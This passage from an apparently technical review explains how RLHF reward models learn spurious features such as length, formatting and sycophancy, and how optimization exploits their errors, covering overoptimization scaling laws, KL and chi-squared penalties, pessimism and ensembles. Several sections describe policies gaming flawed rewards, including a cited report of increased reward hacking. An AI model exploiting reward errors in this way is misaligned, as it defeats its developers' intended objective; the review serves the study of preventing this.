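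$$\max\; I(\hat z;\,x,y_1,y_2)-\lambda\, I(\hat z;\,b),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for long texts, so DIR replaces each with a bound. The Bradley–Terry loss supplies a lower bound on the preference term, so minimizing that loss pushes the term up.

The other term needs an upper bound, which DIR builds in two steps. The prediction depends on the responses only through the internal representation $H$, so it can't contain more information about $b$ than $H$ does. A small extra network $q$ then tries to guess $b$ from $H$. The bound is

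$$I(H;b)\;\lesssim\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b\mid H)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b'\mid H)\big],$$

where $b$ is the pair's own attribute and $b'$ is that of a randomly chosen pair. Suppose the longer response is the first one in half the pairs. If $q$ gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the two averages are −0.11 and −1.20, so the penalty is 1.10. If $q$ can only guess, both averages are −0.69 and the penalty is zero.

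In each training step, DIR first trains $q$ to guess the attribute better, then updates the reward model to lower both the Bradley–Terry loss and the penalty. (The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which seems to be a mistake, since minimizing the printed version would add information about the attribute.) The bound is reliable only if $q$ guesses well, because a weak $q$ could miss information about length that the scoring layer still uses.

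Li and colleagues tested whether DIR makes reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B depend less on length. The ordinary model's scores had a 0.533 correlation with response length on the benchmark RM-Bench. DIR reduced this only to 0.468, though no other method they tested did better. The preferred texts in the training data averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, so the model didn't obviously learn to favour length from the data. The correlation may come from the base model, or the longer responses in the benchmark may be better.

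A policy optimized on the DIR model averaged 66.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the starting model. About three quarters of this gain came from the trivia test TriviaQA. The policy also wrote shorter replies, averaging 679 tokens against 754. A simple penalty per token lowered the average score to 61.4%.

In the formatting experiment, the training data included a small number of added pairs in which the two responses had the same content and the one with bold text or a list was labeled as preferred. Bold pairs were 0.7% of the data and list pairs 1.4%. The ordinary reward model then chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. So few pairs can have such a large effect because only the format could explain their labels. DIR brought both rates to about 52%. It raised accuracy on three of the four parts of RewardBench and lowered it on the other, from 98.3%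 to 93.0%.

To test sycophancy, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into some responses, more often into the preferred ones. In one setting, 40% of the pairs had this phrase, and they added it to the worse response in every test pair. The ordinary model was right 82.6% of the time and DIR 88.6%. One fixed phrase is much easier to detect than the agreement that Fein and colleagues tested, so this result doesn't show that DIR would succeed where removing a direction failed.

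Correcting for length and sycophancy together improved on the ordinary model in both respects, but by less than correcting for either one alone. In the same setting, the model with both corrections was right on 84.4% of the pairs with the added phrase.

### When length does reflect quality

Both methods need the unwanted feature to be separable from quality, and length often isn't. Suppose the better response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, and the longer one comes first in half of them. A perfect reward model's choices would then contain information about length, because quality does. A model whose choices contained no information about length would have to choose the first response equally often whether it was longer or shorter. The first response is better 80% of the time when it is longer and 20% of the time when it is shorter, so such a model would be right on at most 70% of pairs.

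DIR handles this through $\lambda$, which developers set by trial and error. Accuracy on RewardBench peaked at $\lambda=1$ and dropped significantly at $\lambda=10$, although the correlation with length kept falling. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on the hard pairs but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy pairs. Li and colleagues explain that simple heuristics are often enough to judge the easy pairs, so removing those heuristics lowers accuracy.

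Mechanistic reward shaping handles it by choosing examples in which length varies and correctness doesn't. The aim is to stop padding from changing which solution wins, while leaving other links between length and quality in place if the network represents them separately. These examples also supply information that the preference pairs may lack. In the toy data, where length and correctness always coincide, DIR cannot separate them, but a developer could still write a short version of a correct long answer. This requires knowing which answers are equally good, which is easy for school mathematics but much harder for advice or essays, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge.

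Stated confidence poses the same problem, since it is useful when it matches accuracy. In another test, the researchers attached a confidence level of low, medium or high to answers and removed the directions for those levels. In the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, this raised the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Skywork model based on Llama, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing only half of each component left the correlation unchanged. The right amount to remove therefore depends on how much real information the feature already carries in that model, and finding it requires answers that have been checked for correctness.

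### Features that nobody named

Each remedy starts with a person naming a feature and deciding that it shouldn't count. That decision is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the preference pairs don't contain it. Such decisions can be debatable. For example, SEAL's 17 spoiler features include breaking privacy and sexually explicit content, which the developers of a harmless assistant presumably want a reward model to penalize.

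The feature also needs a precise definition. An older correction for length fits one curve of score against length over all prompts and subtracts it. When Fein and colleagues re-tested it, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length over all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy's candidate replies are compared with other replies to the same prompt, and within a prompt the correction made all four newer models score shorter replies higher. For three of them, this bias was larger than the original one.

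Correcting for one known feature leaves the influence of unidentified features in place and can even increase it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, optimized a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty on length. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

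A simple case, similar to the one in their proof, shows how this can happen. Suppose the features of the starting policy's replies are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The exact solution of the usual objective then shifts the average of the features by $\Sigma g/\beta$, where $g$ contains the weights. Removing the weight on length, $g_L$, changes the average of any other feature $j$ by

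$$-\,\frac{\Sigma_{jL}\,g_L}{\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta=1$, the weight on length is $g_L=0.5$, length has a variance of 1, and its covariance with confidence is −0.4 because longer replies hedge more. Removing the weight on length lowers average length by 0.5 and raises average confidence by 0.2, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed. If the covariance were zero, average confidence wouldn't change.

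The covariance is a property of the policy's replies, so a fixed set of test responses may not reveal it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, correction and test data can be consistent with a clean improvement, an improvement with side effects, a shift to another bias, or an overcorrection that removes something useful, depending on the starting policy. This is true even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test response.

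Length and sycophancy could interact in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour them. But sycophancy didn't change significantly in the experiment with the length penalty.

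Developers can detect a shift by optimizing one policy with the correction and one without, then comparing the true quality and other unwanted features of the two policies' replies. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to make this comparison. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and note that finding no shift in the measured features doesn't rule out a shift in others.

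## What optimization does when the reward model generalizes wrongly

A reward model that has learned the wrong feature does little harm if it only scores replies. It does more harm when developers optimize a policy on its scores, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including replies that the reward model overrates.

### Two matches

By the no-free-lunch theorem for search, an optimizer beats random search only on functions whose structure it matches. In RLHF, that function is the learned reward. If training raises the learned reward, the optimizer matches it, but this isn't evidence that the reward model's inductive bias matches the intended objective, which the optimizer never evaluates. RLHF needs both matches, so a better optimizer can't make up for a reward model that generalizes wrongly.

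Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with intended rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0. The learned reward matches these values except that it gives the third response 1. The third response makes up 0.1% of the data, and the other two share the rest equally. The mean absolute error is 0.001, but an optimizer that maximizes the learned reward chooses the third response, which has a regret of 0.9, the largest possible.

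Weaker optimization does better. *Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest learned score. If the starting policy produces each response as often as it occurs in the data, the average results are:

| Number of samples $n$ | Learned reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
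| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Eight samples almost always include the second response and rarely include the third. A thousand samples include the third 63% of the time. Someone who saw only the eight-sample result might conclude that the reward model was good, because eight samples are usually too few to expose its error.

### Low average error and large regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an *error-regret mismatch* in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They define the error $\epsilon$ as the average absolute difference between learned and intended reward over the data distribution $D$, divided by the range of the intended reward. They scale regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1, and assume the policy is optimal for the learned reward.

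Their first result is reassuring. If the data give every action in every situation some probability, then a low enough error guarantees low regret. To keep regret below $L$, it is enough that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(r)}\cdot D_{\min}\cdot L ,$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total intended reward, $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts for less, and $D_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the data give to any action in any situation. $D_{\min}$ appears because a small average can hide a large error on a rare response. In the example, $\gamma=0$, the two ranges are equal and $D_{\min}=0.001$. Keeping regret below 0.1 requires an error below 0.00007, about 16 times smaller than the actual scaled error of 0.0011.

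The second result starts from a fixed error level. Suppose the data distribution gives everything a high-regret policy does a total probability below $\epsilon$. Then some reward function has an error below $\epsilon$ and makes this policy optimal. It matches the intended reward everywhere except where the bad policy goes, and it gives the maximum reward there. Some tasks have so many bad policies that every data distribution leaves at least one of them with a total probability below $\epsilon$. For example, if a single prompt has 101 bad responses, at least one of them must have a probability below 1%, so a reward model with an error below 1% can still make that response optimal.

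The two theorems are compatible because the first lets the required error depend on the data, while the second fixes the error before choosing the data. The first theorem gives little assurance for language models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ replies of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has probability below $10^{-510}$, and nobody can measure an error that small.

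These are worst-case results, since they cover every learned reward with a low average error. A real learner produces only some of these rewards, and one with a suitable inductive bias might never give a terrible reply the top score. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, a guarantee requires an assumption about how the learner generalizes.

Average error can also be high when regret is zero, because the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores adds to the error without changing which response scores highest. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract each prompt's average score before measuring the error. They show that bounding this centred error also bounds regret, but the regret bound still depends on how well the data cover the relevant responses.

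### Learned and intended reward under growing pressure

Measuring the mismatch in language models requires knowing the intended reward of many optimized replies, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the intended reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning.

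The gold reward rose at first and then fell, as in the three-response example. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the starting one, and found that the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization lowers it. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient.) For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

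Random error in the learned reward can't explain why the intended reward falls under heavy optimization. Suppose the learned reward is the intended reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. If we choose responses with a high learned reward, the intended reward rises on average by a share $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of the gain in learned reward. That share is half when the variances are equal, and it is always positive, so more optimization never lowers the intended reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses outside the training distribution, such as overlong answers, whose scores depend on the reward model's inductive bias.

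*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

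Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that has seen $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL budget $K$ can then improve on the starting policy by at most

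$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and contain no information about the others, and the best of $2M$ random draws exceeds the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. A budget beyond about $\log(pM)$ gains nothing. If $p=1$, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37%.

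They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts, then optimized against them with up to 8,192 samples on each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. This fit hardly distinguishes the two, though tests on the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. Curves in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained only 80% and 57%.

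The experiment is better evidence for the slow growth than for the theory behind it. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about any response outside it, so the learner has no useful inductive bias. But the test prompts were all new, so the proxies could improve replies to them only by generalizing. The similar growth may therefore have a different cause.

Both experiments also leave out errors by human raters, because the gold model supplies the labels and defines success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people want is another source of overoptimization.

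### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

In the three-response example, the exact solution of the usual KL-penalized objective gives the third response a probability of 0.5% when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1. The average intended reward is then 0.89, up from 0.70 under the starting policy. At $\beta=0.01$, the third response has a probability of 98% and the average intended reward is 0.02. Developers can get the good outcome by choosing the right $\beta$, but they can't find it from the learned reward alone. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

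Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch persists under such penalties. Suppose the third response has a starting probability of one in a million and a learned score of 3. The mean error is only 0.000003, yet at $\beta=0.1$ the optimized policy gives this response 99.96% of the time. The penalty for always choosing a response with starting probability $q$ is $\beta\log(1/q)$, which is about 1.4 here. As $q$ falls, this penalty grows slowly, while the response's contribution to the average error shrinks quickly. If scores were clipped at 1, the policy would give the response only about five times in a million, so a KL penalty protects much better when the learned reward has an upper limit.

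*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result of optimization depends on how common extreme errors in the learned reward are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the starting policy's replies score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% raises the average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 from the starting policy. Raising the probability of scores above a million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$ gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying almost identical to the starting policy, and its intended reward need not improve.

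If the error is light-tailed and independent of the intended reward, weakening the penalty instead makes the intended reward grow without limit, provided that the intended reward is light-tailed and unbounded above. Kwa and colleagues found the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from its starting policy and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The independence condition is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues say it seems false in practice, and it clearly fails if errors come from features like length that are linked to quality.

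Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use an assumption that developers could check more easily. They call a learned reward $\hat r$ a proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the intended reward $r$ on the behaviour of a base policy $\pi_0$. After scaling both to the same mean and spread, $\hat r$ equals $\rho r$ plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with $r$ under $\pi_0$. The average of this error under a new policy $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where the $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved. The improvement in intended reward, in standard deviations, is therefore at least

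$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{improvement in }\hat r\;-\;\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right).$$

In the three-response example the correlation is 0.988. Always giving the second response has a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1, and the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.85 standard deviations. Always giving the third has a divergence of 999, which lowers the guarantee to −3.5 standard deviations, so an optimizer that maximizes this bound would avoid it. The $\chi^2$ penalty works better than KL here because for a rare response it grows with $1/q$ rather than $\log(1/q)$.

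For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, this kept performance from falling below the base policy's while still allowing improvement. But the strength of the penalty depends on the correlation $\rho$, which developers have to estimate. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of missing the third response, in which case the estimated correlation would be 1 and the penalty zero.

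Limiting the optimizer's ability has a similar effect to limiting how far it moves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective over outcomes does worse than one that acts at random. With the right limit on the agent's capability, the same objective gives valuable results. One condition is that optimizing an arbitrary objective is much worse than acting at random. For example, a robot controlled by a random network falls over, but a superintelligent robot maximizing a random reward might rearrange the world. The condition is plausible for powerful agents, but the theorem assumes it.

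### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

Many methods train the reward model and the policy together. Raters compare clips of the policy's behaviour, their comparisons update the reward model, and the policy trains further on the updated model. Good behaviour from the final policy doesn't guarantee that the reward model has captured the objective. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether it had by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. They call it a *relearning failure* when the new policy performs badly.

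In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The labels were synthetic and came from the true reward, so the reward model could not learn bias from human raters. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparison, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. The original policies improved with more training, but the new policies trained on the learned rewards got worse.

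McKinney and colleagues suggest that well-trained policies mostly produced good clips, so the reward model was trained on few comparisons between bad and mediocre running, which a new policy needs in order to learn. The original policy had already passed through that stage under earlier versions of the reward. They argue that a reward that works only for the policy trained with it is better seen as an aid to policy learning than as a learned objective. The tasks were simple and the evidence for their explanation is indirect, but the experiment shows why a good policy isn't enough to validate a reward model.

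Correcting a reward after it fails can help. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to update flawed rewards, and new policies trained on the updated rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic, glucose control and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance fell when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps in both, which limits optimization to the level at which the repair was tested.

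### Pessimistic estimates

A *pessimistic* method lowers a response's estimated reward when the data leave that reward uncertain. Suppose a learner on the toy data keeps both correctness and length as candidate scores and gives each response the lower of the two. Correct long answers get 1 and all others get 0. The policy then writes correct long answers, which is safe, although the learner still hasn't learned that length doesn't matter. If its inductive bias had ruled out correctness and kept only length, pessimism would not have helped.

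Theoretical guarantees depend on the same condition. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their pessimistic method judges each policy by the lowest value it gets from any set of weights that fits the comparisons well. They construct a problem with four actions where choosing the action with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, for any number of comparisons above one. The pessimistic method's regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons, but this generally requires data that cover the best policy's behaviour well. The method can't identify a good response if the data don't support its value.

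In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) made the reward model itself pessimistic. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned it to predict the labels while giving low scores to the responses that best-of-n sampling would pick, relative to a reference policy's responses. On a summarization data set, summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time with the ordinary model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. A policy trained on the pessimistic model without a KL penalty also performed well despite moving far from the data distribution, so distance alone is a crude measure of risk. Their guarantee applies only to comparisons with policies that the data cover.

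*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism has benefits for best-of-n sampling in what it describes as a simplified abstraction. Caution in one stage of training need not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model closer to its reference policy during offline training increased reward hacking when training continued online.

### Ensembles

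Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, hoping that their errors cancel. Suppose each of $J$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two models have an average correlation of $c$. The averaged score then has an error variance of

$$v=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,c\right).$$

If reward models' errors have correlation $c=0.5$, averaging five models reduces error variance as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models does better than two independent ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows how this affects a policy that picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates. If errors in the scores are no more extreme than normally distributed ones with variance $v$, the policy's expected regret relative to the best candidate is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$. With $c=0.5$, using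 five models instead of one lowers this bound by 23%, and no number of models lowers it by more than 29%.

Ensembles worked much better in McKinney and colleagues' other task, a grid with two rooms. Single reward networks gave high scores to random places the original policy had rarely visited, and many new policies trained on them went there and earned almost nothing. When new policies were trained on the average of five networks, all of them did at least as well as the original. The networks made largely different errors in the unvisited room, so averaging removed most of them.

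Averaging reward models' scores doesn't remove an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal such an error, because subtracting any amount from a response's true quality and adding it to every model's error leaves every score unchanged. Five reward models that all favour length would score a long wrong answer too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but left errors that every member made.

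Finding an error that all the reward models in an ensemble share requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks answers. If that measure is noisy, its noise looks the same as a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that adding a second measure with independent errors makes it possible to tell the two apart.

### New labels for the optimized policy

Penalties, pessimism and ensembles use information that the developers already have. Asking raters to compare the optimized policy's responses adds information about the intended objective. In the three-response example, a few comparisons of the third response with the second would show that the learned reward is wrong. In the toy case, a policy optimized for length would produce the long wrong answers that the original data lacked, and raters could then compare them.

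Gao and colleagues calculated what repeated labelling should achieve if each of $k$ rounds trains a new reward model and covers an equal part of the distance $d$. Assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward is

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Repetition adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward, so it reduces the loss that $\beta$ describes but not the part of the shortfall that comes from random noise. Taken literally, the formula makes the peak gold reward $k$ times as high with $k$ rounds as with one. This can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when rounds are very short. They derived it from their fitted curves and did not test it.

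*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes the cheaper alternative of giving more weight to existing comparisons that resemble the current policy's replies. This can help when the data contain a few relevant comparisons, but not when they contain none, as in the toy data.

Repeated labelling can correct a wrong generalization only as far as the labels are right, since each new round repeats any bias the raters have. Labelling mostly the latest policy's behaviour can also produce a reward that works for that policy but fails for a new one, as in HalfCheetah, so developers need to keep comparisons of worse behaviour in the data.

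## How much inductive bias a high-dimensional reward requires

New labels correct a reward model only on replies that raters have seen, and each comparison provides at most one bit of information because it has two possible outcomes. The learner's inductive bias has to supply the rest of the information the model needs to score other replies well. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how much information the inductive bias must supply.

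They start from a very broad set of hypotheses, meant to contain every function that a sensible learner might produce, with a probability distribution over it. Some hypotheses fit the training data, and some of those also generalize, meaning that their error on the test distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. *Inductive bias complexity* is

$$\tilde I=-\log_2 P\big(\text{test error}\le\varepsilon \;\big|\; \text{the hypothesis fits the training data}\big).$$

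If half of the hypotheses that fit the training data generalize, the task requires 1 bit of inductive bias, and if one in 1,024 does, it requires 10 bits. The no-free-lunch theorem for learning implies that some inductive bias is necessary, and this definition measures how much is needed for a particular task and training set.

### Counting rankings

Suppose the designers want every correct response to rank above every incorrect one, and responses also differ in $k$ irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether the response is long. There are $n=2^k$ kinds of correct response and $n$ kinds of incorrect response. Suppose also that all strict rankings of the $2n$ kinds are equally likely before training, and that the training data consist of one pair, in which a correct response ranks above an incorrect one.

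Half of the $(2n)!$ rankings fit that pair. A ranking meets the objective if the correct responses fill the top $n$ places, which can happen in $(n!)^2$ ways. The share of fitting rankings that succeed is therefore

$$\frac{(n!)^2}{(2n)!/2}=\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

With length as the only irrelevant feature, 4 of the 12 fitting rankings succeed, so the task requires 1.6 bits of inductive bias. A second feature, such as bold text, lowers the share to 1 in 35 (5.1 bits), and a third lowers it to 1 in 6,435 (12.7 bits). After that, each extra feature roughly doubles the number of bits. The requirement grows even though the objective stays the same, because each feature gives rankings another way to go wrong.

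The number of bits required depends on how much error the designers tolerate. With length alone, there are four comparisons between a correct and an incorrect response. If the designers allow one of them to be wrong, 7 of the 12 rankings are acceptable and the requirement falls to 0.8 bits.

More pairs also reduce the inductive bias required. A pair whose two kinds of response have not appeared before rules out half of the rankings that fit the data and none of the successful ones, so it removes one bit. With three features, eight such pairs cover all 16 kinds of response and leave 5.7 bits. A pair that reuses a kind of response removes less. In the case with length alone, once the correct long response has beaten the incorrect short one, learning that it also beats the incorrect long one removes only 0.6 bits, because the first win already made the second likely.

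Restricting the model class can reduce the number of bits required by far more. The table gives the bits required after one training pair under three sets of hypotheses. In the first, either response can win any comparison, regardless of the results of other comparisons. The second contains all strict rankings of the responses. In the third, the score is a weighted sum of correctness and the $k$ features, with each weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A weighted sum meets the objective when the weight on correctness exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other weights, which is true for a fraction $1/(k+1)!$ of the sums that fit the training pair.

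| Irrelevant features | Any winner in each pair | Any strict ranking | Weighted sum of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 63 | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1,048,575 | 2,041 | 25.3 |

The difference between the first and second columns is the gain from assuming a score at all, which lets labels on some pairs inform others, as Formenti and colleagues argued. The step to the third column also makes data more valuable. With three features, eight pairs reduce the requirement for weighted sums to zero if each pair compares a correct response with the incorrect one that differs from it in every feature. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that relatively few comparisons are enough in principle when the true reward is linear in known properties.

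A restriction to weighted sums has to suit the objective. Suppose the designers prefer correct answers to be long and incorrect ones to be short. No weighted sum of correctness and length produces that ranking, because the weight on length would have to be both positive and negative. The share of successful hypotheses is then zero, so the required inductive bias is infinite and no amount of data helps.

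The figure also doesn't show which objective is right. If the designers wanted every long response to rank above every short one, 4 of the 12 rankings would meet that objective, the same number as for correctness.

### The upper bound

For real tasks nobody can list the hypotheses, so Boopathy and colleagues derive an upper bound. They describe each hypothesis by a list of parameters $\theta$, with the target at $\theta^*$, and assume that all hypotheses are equally likely. Let $W$ be the average distance one would have to move the training inputs to make them match the test distribution. Then

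$$\tilde I\le-\log_2 P\left(\text{distance}(\theta,\theta^*)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\mathcal L}\,L_f\,W}\;\Big|\;\theta\text{ fits the training data}\right).$$

$L_{\mathcal L}$ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. $L_f$ limits how much changing the parameters can alter the way predictions vary across inputs.

The argument is that a hypothesis with no error on a training input can have only a small error on a nearby test input if its parameters are close to the target's, because the error grows at most in proportion to both distances. Every fitting hypothesis within the stated radius of $\theta^*$ therefore generalizes. Fitting hypotheses outside the radius may also generalize, so the share inside it is a lower bound on the share that generalizes. This gives an upper bound on the inductive bias required.

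The proof needs a loss that depends only on the difference between prediction and target and is zero only when they are equal. Squared error qualifies, but the share of wrong answers does not, as noted in the paper, and neither does the Bradley–Terry loss, which never reaches zero. For a reward model, one could apply the bound to the squared difference between learned and intended scores. The training and test distributions may differ, so in principle the bound covers an optimized policy's replies. The further those replies are from the training data, the larger $W$ is and the smaller the radius.

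### Dimension and resolution

To calculate the bound, Boopathy and colleagues assume that the inputs lie on spheres, one for each class. The dimension $m$ of these spheres is the *intrinsic dimension* of the data, the number of independent ways the inputs vary. It can be much smaller than the number of values in an input. An image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has more than 150,000 pixel values, but they estimate that the dataset's intrinsic dimension is 48.

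The hypotheses are all functions that one can build by adding up waves on these spheres, down to a shortest wavelength $\delta$. This wavelength is the resolution, the smallest change in an input that matters for the task. If $K$ is the highest order of wave allowed, which is roughly proportional to $1/\delta$, the number of waves is

$$E=\binom{m+K-1}{m}+\binom{m+K}{m}.$$

With $m=2$ and $K=10$ there are 121 waves. Doubling $K$ raises this to 441, while doubling $m$ raises it to 1,716. When $K$ is large, $E$ grows roughly as $K^m$, which is exponential in the dimension $m$ and polynomial in the resolution $K$. The degree of the polynomial is $m$, so finer resolution adds relatively few waves only when $m$ is small. In the limit of large $K$, doubling $K$ multiplies $E$ by 4 when $m=2$ and by about $10^{14}$ when $m=48$. The same growth appears if one divides the input space into small cubes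 and lets a hypothesis choose an output for each, because every added dimension multiplies the number of cubes.

With $d$ classes and $n$ training examples, the estimated inductive bias required is $(2d^2E-nd)$ times a sum of logarithms. The target error $\varepsilon$ matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. The number of examples also matters little, because each one removes only $d$ of the $2d^2E$ parameters. Boopathy and colleagues explain that without strong inductive biases, an example gives information only about nearby inputs. They roughly calculate that covering the range of ImageNet pictures finely enough would take $10^{153}$ examples.

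MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an estimated intrinsic dimension of 14, requires about $10^{16}$ bits of inductive bias. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, has dimension 27 and requires $3\times10^{32}$ bits. For ImageNet, the paper gives $3.6\times10^{41}$ bits in one place and $2.5\times10^{43}$ in another. Adding an irrelevant second digit to every MNIST image raises the requirement from $10^{16}$ to about $10^{26}$ bits, much as irrelevant features raised it in the ranking example.

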